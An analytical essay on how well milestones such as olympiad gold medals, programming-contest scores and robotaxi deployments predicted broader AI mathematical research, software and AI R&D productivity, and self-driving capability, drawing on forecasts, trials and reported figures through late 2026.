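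AlphaProof's most impressive success was problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. But Epoch AI found the method disappointing. The problem describes a property of a function, and AlphaProof applied that property repeatedly to work through a long list of cases. None of the seven solutions in the official grading guide resembles AlphaProof's. AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems, which seemed to require real insight.

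Four complete solutions would have earned gold in three of the ten contests up to 2024. So, setting aside the time limit, a system with no wider abilities could have won gold in an easier year.

OpenAI announced its result on July 19, 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Willison notes that both models scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and failing problem 6, on which only 6 of the 630 human contestants got full marks. OpenAI's model worked under exam conditions, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The company said it had used general-purpose techniques and hadn't built the model for the olympiad. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls this the most impressive part. Google used a custom version of its Gemini language model.

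In 2015, the commenter had imagined a specialized program earning this score, but a very different kind of system earned it. One Manifold trader had expected the winner to be more than "just an LLM" (a large language model). Epoch AI's writer had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and expected it to succeed mostly by grinding through the problems. The writer had given only a 5% chance that a language model would find a clearly creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest, but two language models solved problem 3.

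The type of system matters because people cared about the medal as a sign of wider ability. A gold for AlphaProof would have been weak evidence of that ability, since the program could only write formal proofs. A gold for a language model was much better evidence, because the same methods also produce models that write software and answer questions about law. The forecasts in the table don't distinguish between these outcomes, so a forecaster who expected a narrow program to win could have been right about the date for the wrong reason.

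The Manifold market didn't resolve until December 9, almost five months after the announcements, when Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

### From contest problems to open ones

Several tests are meant to fall between contests and research. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, so it doesn't include proofs. First Proof, from February 2026, required proofs of ten statements that had come up in mathematicians' own research and that they had already proved but not published. Both are much closer to research than the olympiad is, but someone still knows beforehand that each problem has a solution.

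Some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind have been listed as open even though they were already solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found them in published papers that were missing from the website that listed the problems as open. Finding existing solutions is useful work for a research assistant, but it isn't the same as solving an open problem.

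In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On October 6 it released more than 370 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is intractable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her as saying that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumors of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their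 own before the proof came out.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The evening before the release, a dinner guest had asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away.

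Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the standard statement of the hypothesis and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches it. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proven never to accept a false proof.

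On the same day, another mathematician's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

About 14 months passed between the gold medals and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, and 16 between the medals and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

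### Did the medal predict the proofs?

A shared cause probably explains most of the sequence. Developers were training general language models to reason for longer, which first raised their contest scores and then put open problems within reach. Before the contest, Epoch AI had asked whether scaling up trial-and-error training would work or stall, and the medals suggested that it was working. AlphaProof's silver, won with a different kind of system, was not followed by similar progress on open problems, and Google published little about the program over the next year.

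According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a three-person team at OpenAI set out to use olympiad problems to train a model to think on its own for hours. The problems therefore helped develop this ability as well as test it. The medal itself probably made much less difference than the training did.

The medal was a better predictor than Epoch AI expected. Its writer had thought that gold for a language model would be helpful for mathematicians "but not clearly more", which was too cautious, at least about mathematics. But one case can't show how reliable a signal is. If the 2024 problems had been easier and AlphaProof had won gold, the interval before the Navier–Stokes solution would have been about 26 months instead of 14, and the medal would have gone to a much less general system. The proofs also don't settle Christiano's larger question,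 which was about transformative AI by 2040.

It also isn't clear that the proofs show the research ability people had in mind. They have most of the features that olympiad solutions lack. Nobody knew for certain that the statements were true, the proofs are very long, and Moshkovitz's description suggests real invention. But people had chosen the questions long before, and Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

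These details would matter a lot to anyone forecasting the Metaculus question about when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published after peer review. The Riemann proof fits both conditions badly, because an expert guided the work and there is no ordinary paper for a journal to review. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may fit better, but a strict reader could still ask how much help the model had.

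### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Some mathematicians think that even a fully independent AI proof would not achieve the main goal of mathematics, which is understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for that goal. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark and rushing to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

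The declaration describes a case of drift, although it doesn't use the word. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding because a person could do it only by having new insights, which others could then study, simplify and eventually put in a textbook. In the earlier formula, P(yes | no target) was close to zero. The Riemann proof raised it a lot, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but mostly don't know why. Alpöge tried to produce a written version, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

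Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but refused to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who want the solution itself and use understanding to reach it. The second group includes many good mathematicians, and Gowers doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

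Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains more critical replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so building on machine proofs extends an existing habit. This is true, but somebody usually did understand those theorems. He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by GPS. This comparison is weaker, because sailors wanted to know where they were and didn't need to understand the method.

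M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding is the goal. But he points out that mathematical institutions have rewarded output for decades, for instance by judging postdocs on their publication lists, and he thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming so good at producing it. This seems right, and it means that the profession was using output as a proxy for understanding long before AI became good at producing it.

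Mathematicians may still come to understand these proofs. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide to the argument written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. Moshkovitz got OpenAI's Astra to reconstruct a key claim of the Unique Games proof by combining passages from all over the paper. If AI gets better at explaining proofs, the gap between solving a problem and understanding the solution could shrink again.

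Other mathematicians take the same results as evidence about AI itself. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. Ben Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see how fast AI is progressing without relying on what AI companies say. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. He is impatient with people who now name a later milestone instead. Whether a human can read the proof matters little to someone who wants to know how capable AI has become.

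## Programming contests, software work and AI research

Programming contests are a lot like mathematics olympiads, except that a computer marks the answers. Each problem describes a small task exactly, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and gives a few sample inputs and outputs. Contestants write a short program, and the contest's computer runs it on hidden test cases. The program counts as correct if it gets every output right and runs fast enough. A round on Codeforces, the best-known website for these contests, usually takes two or three hours.

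Most people who followed AI's progress in these contests wanted to know when it could do a software engineer's job, or when it could do AI research and so speed up its own development. Software engineers may work for weeks in a codebase of a million lines, for customers who can't say exactly what they want, and colleagues have to review their changes. AI researchers have to choose which experiments to run with limited computing power, then judge whether a good result is real or a fluke without the hidden test cases that contests use to check answers.

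### From average contestant to perfect score

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed roughly as well as the average contestant in programming contests. For each problem it generated up to a million programs, discarded about 99% of them because they failed the sample tests, grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. Most jobs lack the quick automatic test this method needs to reject nearly every program.

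| Date | System | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Codeforces | top 54% on average |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) 2024 | 49th percentile |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Codeforces | rating of about 2,700, above 99.8% of contestants |
| August 2025 | OpenAI reasoning system | IOI 2025 | gold, behind only 5 of 330 people |
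| September 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | ICPC World Finals | 10 of 12 problems |
| September 2025 | OpenAI models | ICPC World Finals | 12 of 12 problems |

The IOI is for high school students. In the ICPC, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and the best team in 2025 solved 11 problems.

The later systems also needed less help from their developers. For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI's engineers designed by hand the strategy o1-ioi used to choose which programs to submit. Its successor o3 checked its own work without such a strategy, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

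A perfect score leaves no room for improvement, so by 2026 contest results were little help in judging which of the best models was the better programmer. Evaluators had moved on to longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. By June, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

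### What people thought success would show

Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, said AlphaCode exceeded his expectations. He had been skeptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm as well as coding it.

In February 2025, Sam Altman said that an internal OpenAI model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming and might be first by the end of the year. The ICPC result roughly supports this. But in July 2025 a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, beat OpenAI's entry at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a ten-hour contest on optimization problems that have no perfect answer. Even a claim that an AI is the best at programming contests therefore depends on which contest is meant.

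People also disagreed about what the ICPC result meant. Quoc Le of Google DeepMind compared it to the victories of Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go, and thought it was bigger because the reasoning was closer to the real world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell found such claims overblown and pointed out that Deep Blue had had almost no effect on applied AI. Russell was right that a contest victory need not lead to anything useful, but the analogy with Deep Blue is weak. Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems with GPT-5, a general model that millions already used for work.

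Forecasts of how AI would perform on longer software tasks were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made hers in January 2026, when the old trend pointed to a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In August she scored ten of her other forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. However, she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Contest problems are about as easy to specify as a task can be. By contrast, no AI had come close to organizing a 100-guest wedding, which involves vendors, changing plans and guests who don't reply.

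### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

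This was after o3 had outscored 99.8% of Codeforces contestants. The comparison isn't perfect, because most of the developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were weaker at contests than o3. But it suggests that strong contest results did not guarantee help in a large codebase that developers already knew.

The 19% figure describes early 2025 and is no longer a good guide. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both results probably understate how much AI helped.

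Developers had come to like AI too much to take part as the study required. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

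Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of a trial, the trial will find no saving.

It was also hard to measure how long each task took, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR calls its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect, and is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks.

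Surveys avoid these problems, but respondents may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the trial in which developers felt faster but were slower, which is a reason to suspect that both estimates are too high. The increase between them is more believable if respondents overestimated by about the same amount for both dates.

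### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported 80%. The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much of the thinking it does, because an engineer might spend a day deciding what to build and then have Claude write all of it.

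Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code output per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose until the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The October filing put code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not use quite the same measure, but if both are about right, code output grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, and nobody thinks that Anthropic's research grew that much.

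Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company calculated it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

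By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. No category of work reached full autonomy. This measure is closer to what people want to know than a share of code, because it covers planning and analysis as well as writing code. But an Anthropic model graded the work of Anthropic models, and it is much harder to check whether Claude led a task than whether it wrote a piece of code. The rise since February is probably real, because a modest bias in the grading couldn't easily produce an increase that large.

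### How much faster AI research has become

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure how much its AI research had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

The published evidence is mostly AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were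 too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 would mean AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but readers can't check most of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

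AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This claim goes further than the evidence, which consists of scores on well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between those scores and broader abilities uncertain. Its estimate therefore has the same weakness as programming contests, but to a much lesser degree, because the index covers far more kinds of task.

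Even so, a doubling is more than most forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Less than three months before the report, the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% under Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model. They have since brought their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher forward to 2027.

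Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires the pace of progress to roughly double and AI automation to plausibly explain the doubling. The company told investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. The official date depends partly on when Anthropic decides it has met the threshold, which is the same problem the announcement markets had.

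### How 45 times the code can give twice the progress

Cotra's post also explains why researchers must have become much more than twice as productive if the pace of progress has doubled. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how well its algorithms use that power. Suppose better algorithms used to provide 60% of progress and more computing power the other 40%. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the pace of progress from 1 to 2 requires algorithms to contribute 1.6 instead of 0.6, which means improving about 2.7 times as fast.

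Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor. Making progress 2.7 times as fast without more experiments would take about 7 times the labor (2.7²). She raises this to roughly 10 times because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

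Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the speed-up at about 12 times, which fits, but the 2025 trial gave us reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up. The square root may also be wrong. If experiments matter more than labor, even a tenfold gain in labor would do less than Cotra supposes. Still, her basic point is sound. Reports of 45 times the code and twice the progress can both be honest, because much of the code may be of little use, and research needs other things besides useful code.

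### More code, slightly more software

Ordinary companies show a similar gap between code and finished products. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all, using a sample of 718 firms. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%. Finished tasks rose by a small amount that could have been chance, and the study ruled out an increase of more than 12%. IT Brew describes a separate study by researchers at MIT and Wharton, in which one kind of coding agent raised lines of code by 741%, submissions for review by 65% and software releases by only 20%.

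In October 2026, the press cited the Harvard result as evidence that more code doesn't mean more software, but Chen and Stratton updated it on November 14. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that, with data through August 2026, agents raised lines of code by 44% and finished tasks by 13.7%, though the increase in tasks is borderline significant. The new estimate is above the old upper limit, so "slightly more software" is now a better summary than "no more". Newer agents may be better at producing usable work, although the set of firms also changed.

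Most of the missing output is held up in code review. After firms adopted agents, the time from submitting code to getting approval rose by 56%, and reviewers left 39% more comments per change. About 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, so a company can't quickly fix the delay by hiring. The extra scrutiny seems to work, because bug reports didn't rise significantly.

These findings are consistent with METR's estimate. The Harvard study counts finished tasks at hundreds of companies that use public tools, while METR looked at benchmark scores at one company that builds the tools and uses stronger models before anyone else. Anthropic also has a review bottleneck, according to The Next Web. But a lot of research code is probably written to run an experiment once, and a wrong result there does less harm than a fault in a bank's payment system. A company can therefore get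 faster at research while code review still delays its products.

### How far ahead the contests ran

Strong contest results came before research ability by roughly a year or two. In February 2026, five months after the perfect ICPC score, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work. That share reached 26% in August, eleven months after the ICPC score and 20 months after o3's Codeforces rating. In mathematics, 14 months passed between the olympiad gold medals and the Navier–Stokes solution.

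The lag is longer if research ability means doing the whole job. In October 2026, 13 months after the ICPC finals, METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". AI still lacks some of the judgment needed to decide what to try next. Anthropic has tested this by comparing the next steps chosen by a model and a person in research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is fast progress, but picking one good step is easier than knowing that a whole project is a dead end.

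A forecaster in 2022 who assumed that automated research would arrive when AI won contest gold would have been slightly too early. The contests were still a reasonable early sign, probably for the same reason that the olympiad medals were.

Lines of code are a worse proxy. Before 2025 they tracked engineering effort fairly well, because a person had to write each line. Claude removed most of that work. Now the amount of code can easily rise a lot without a similar rise in research, so P(yes | no target) has gone up, just as it did when AI became able to prove theorems that nobody understood. Anyone writing a question about AI research today would do better to ask about the pace of model improvement, ideally as measured by an outside group that is allowed to publish its evidence.

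## Self-driving cars: robotaxis in mapped areas and driving anywhere

People have used the phrase "self-driving cars" for several achievements that turned out to lie many years apart. This makes them harder to forecast, though they ought to be easier than AI research ability because anyone can see whether a car has a driver. At the end of 2015, zavaindar (2015) asked Metaculus users *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, and they gave it a 35% chance. It resolved no, and nobody had much reason to dispute that. The same question about 2026 would be harder to settle, because driverless taxis now give over half a million rides a week, but only in areas their operators have chosen.

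### Levels 4 and 5

Careful forecasts usually refer to the levels of driving automation from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a revision of a 2014 standard, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At levels 1 and 2, a person still drives and the car helps, for instance by staying in its lane. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person has to take over when prompted.

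At level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, the places and conditions its makers designed it for. ANSI (2018), the American standards body, says the limits can concern geography, traffic, speed or types of road. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighborhood in good weather.

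Level 5 has no such limits. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces the older wording, which requires the car to handle all road and weather conditions "that can be managed by a human driver".

Level 4 therefore covers both a shuttle that runs along one street on dry afternoons and a car that can drive anywhere in the country except in a blizzard. The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (2020) is about when each level will be commercially available. In November 2025, Metaculus listed October 20, 2020 for level 4 and April 15, 2021 for level 3, presumably the dates on which it judged them to have arrived. If so, level 4 came first, probably because a taxi company can pick a suburb that is easy to drive in, while a carmaker selling level 3 has to rely on ordinary owners to take over in time.

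### How the meaning changed

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every New Year's Day since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a car that could drive with nobody at the wheel and no remote driver. People mostly imagined a family car that would take them wherever they told it to go. The term now usually means a taxi service like the one run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company.

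At least five milestones have gone by the same name:

| Milestone | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides in one district | Waymo was charging for them in a Phoenix suburb by 2021 |
| Driverless rides in many cities | Waymo serves 13 or 15 areas, depending on who counts |
| Driverless rides on freeways | Waymo began in November 2025 and has paused them twice |
| A self-driving car that anyone can buy and use | Not yet |
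| A car that drives anywhere a person could | Not yet |

The fourth milestone could soon be met by Tesla's Cybercab, a two-door car without a steering wheel or pedals that may reach customers by the end of 2026. But Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that those customers won't be able to use it. A question that asked only whether a person could *buy* a car without a steering wheel might still resolve yes.

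### Forecasts, sorted by what they named

Company promises were mostly about the more ambitious milestones. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none of those has come true, even late. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that within a year the company would have a million cars on the road that were so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". An article that Brooks quotes took this to mean level 5. Expectations had fallen by 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen shut down their driverless-car company, Argo AI. The Wall Street Journal quotes Ford's chief executive telling analysts to expect "a very long road".

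Some Metaculus questions named a single place, including one that asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024. The community's final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved no. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, opened a service there in September 2025, about 16 months after the deadline. Even if it had opened in time, the service might not have counted, because Brooks reports that rides were still free at the end of 2025, and free rides are arguably not commercial. In 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance of a yes on a new version of the question with a 2029 deadline.

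Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022) is even more specific, covering a self-driving taxi ride from Oakland to San Francisco during rush hour. It also resolved no, with the community forecast at 1%. Naming the route helps in one respect, because it settles most arguments about the operational design domain in advance. But we can infer little about the rest of the country from a no.

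Other forecasts were about how widely the service would spread. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach ten major US cities before 2025, or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. Metaculus (2020) asked when self-driving taxis would be available to the site's own users. In January 2025, when Waymo already operated in three cities, the median forecast was December 2026, about six years later than the 2020 date for Metaculus's level 4 question.

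The least consistent forecasts are about cars for private buyers. *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*, a Manifold market, requires a level 5 car that ordinary consumers in the US and Europe can get for not much more than the price of an expensive normal car. In April 2025, traders gave this an 83% chance by 2029 but only 72% by 2030. The chance for 2030 can't be lower, because a yes for 2029 is also a yes for 2030. Manifold's *Will a fully autonomous, Level 5 self driving car be available* covers only the US and allows until 2040, so a yes should be far more likely, but a saved copy shows 80%. Neither market's prices deserve much weight, because the first had 68 traders and the second had 51.

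The median Metaculus forecast for level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, was August 2029. In 2025 the site's users also gave a 66% chance that Tesla would be the first company with a million level 4 cars able to use over 90% of public roads in the contiguous US by 2037. Those cars would be close to what most people once meant by self-driving cars, but they would not count as level 5.

### The Carmack-Atwood wager

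In March 2022, the game programmer John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, $10,000 for charity. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if, by January 1, 2030, "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities. The car must do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters or emergencies, and the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". A major city is any of the ten most populous in the US.

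These terms don't fit together well. Level 5 has no geographic limit, so a strict reader would require that a car that picks up passengers in Phoenix could also drive them to a ranch in Montana. But then there is little reason to mention cities. A looser reader could accept a service that handles everything a person could handle inside a big city and stops at its edge, which would be a great achievement but level 4 under SAE's definitions.

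The bet is easier for Carmack to win if he can choose the city, because "all conditions" includes heavy snow in Chicago but hardly any in Phoenix, although the plural "cities" suggests that one isn't enough. "Zero human attention" presumably refers to the passenger, but it could also rule out help from a remote employee when the car gets stuck. Atwood's post doesn't name a judge, so the two men will have to agree on how to interpret these terms.

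Traders noticed similar problems in *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*, a Manifold market whose description links to the bet. They argued over whether services with remote helpers count. One trader sold all their shares, citing "too many uncertainties around resolution".

### The same forecast under two readings

A lenient reader counts any public taxi service with nobody at the wheel, even if it covers a limited area and has remote helpers. A strict reader excludes remote help and, where a forecast mentions level 5, limited areas as well. Three forecasts change from right to wrong between the two:

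| Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no driverless taxi with fixed stops in a major US city before 2021 | Wrong by a few months, if a Phoenix suburb counts as Phoenix | Right |
| Brooks: no driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Wrong by eight years | Right so far |
| Carmack: level 5 in major cities by 2030 | Already right, in Phoenix and Los Angeles | Not yet met |

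In January 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032, but that it wasn't what people had expected, because humans were involved in its operation. He marks such cases separately in his scorecard.

Still, he phrased nearly all of his predictions as "no earlier than" a date, so only an early arrival can prove them wrong. Reading a milestone more strictly can therefore improve his score but can't lower it. Executives who promised self-driving cars by 2020 have the opposite incentive, since only a lenient reading could make them right, though Musk's prediction of a million cars is wrong on either reading.

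Brooks sometimes also forecasts the lenient version. In 2025 he wrote that even services with remote operators wouldn't reach 50 cities by 2028. A year later he noted that to reach 50, Waymo would have to double its number of cities in 2026, as it had promised, and then quintuple it in 2027.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company analyzed its own record of over 270 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, so its cars drove roughly 100 million more in the next six months.

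Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, which means many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. This is a fair point, but the older miles could understate how good the current system is as well as overstate it, since newer software may well be better.

Independent evidence agrees with the company's. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) notes that the comparison is difficult because about half of all crashes are never reported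 to the police.

The IIHS study left out freeways because Waymo didn't carry passengers on them at the time, and the company has had the most trouble on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. No one was hurt, but on November 11 California called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways.

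Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five markets that had them, out of 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, or 15 according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year, in May, and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It brought the rides back from late July, but the cars entered closed work zones again. A question about driverless freeway rides could have resolved yes in November 2025, and the answer would be out of date a year later.

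Tesla is well behind but growing fast. Its Austin service began in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In August 2026, the cars there seemed to be running without one (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Its unsupervised driving rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari couldn't tell whether this included supervised ones (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

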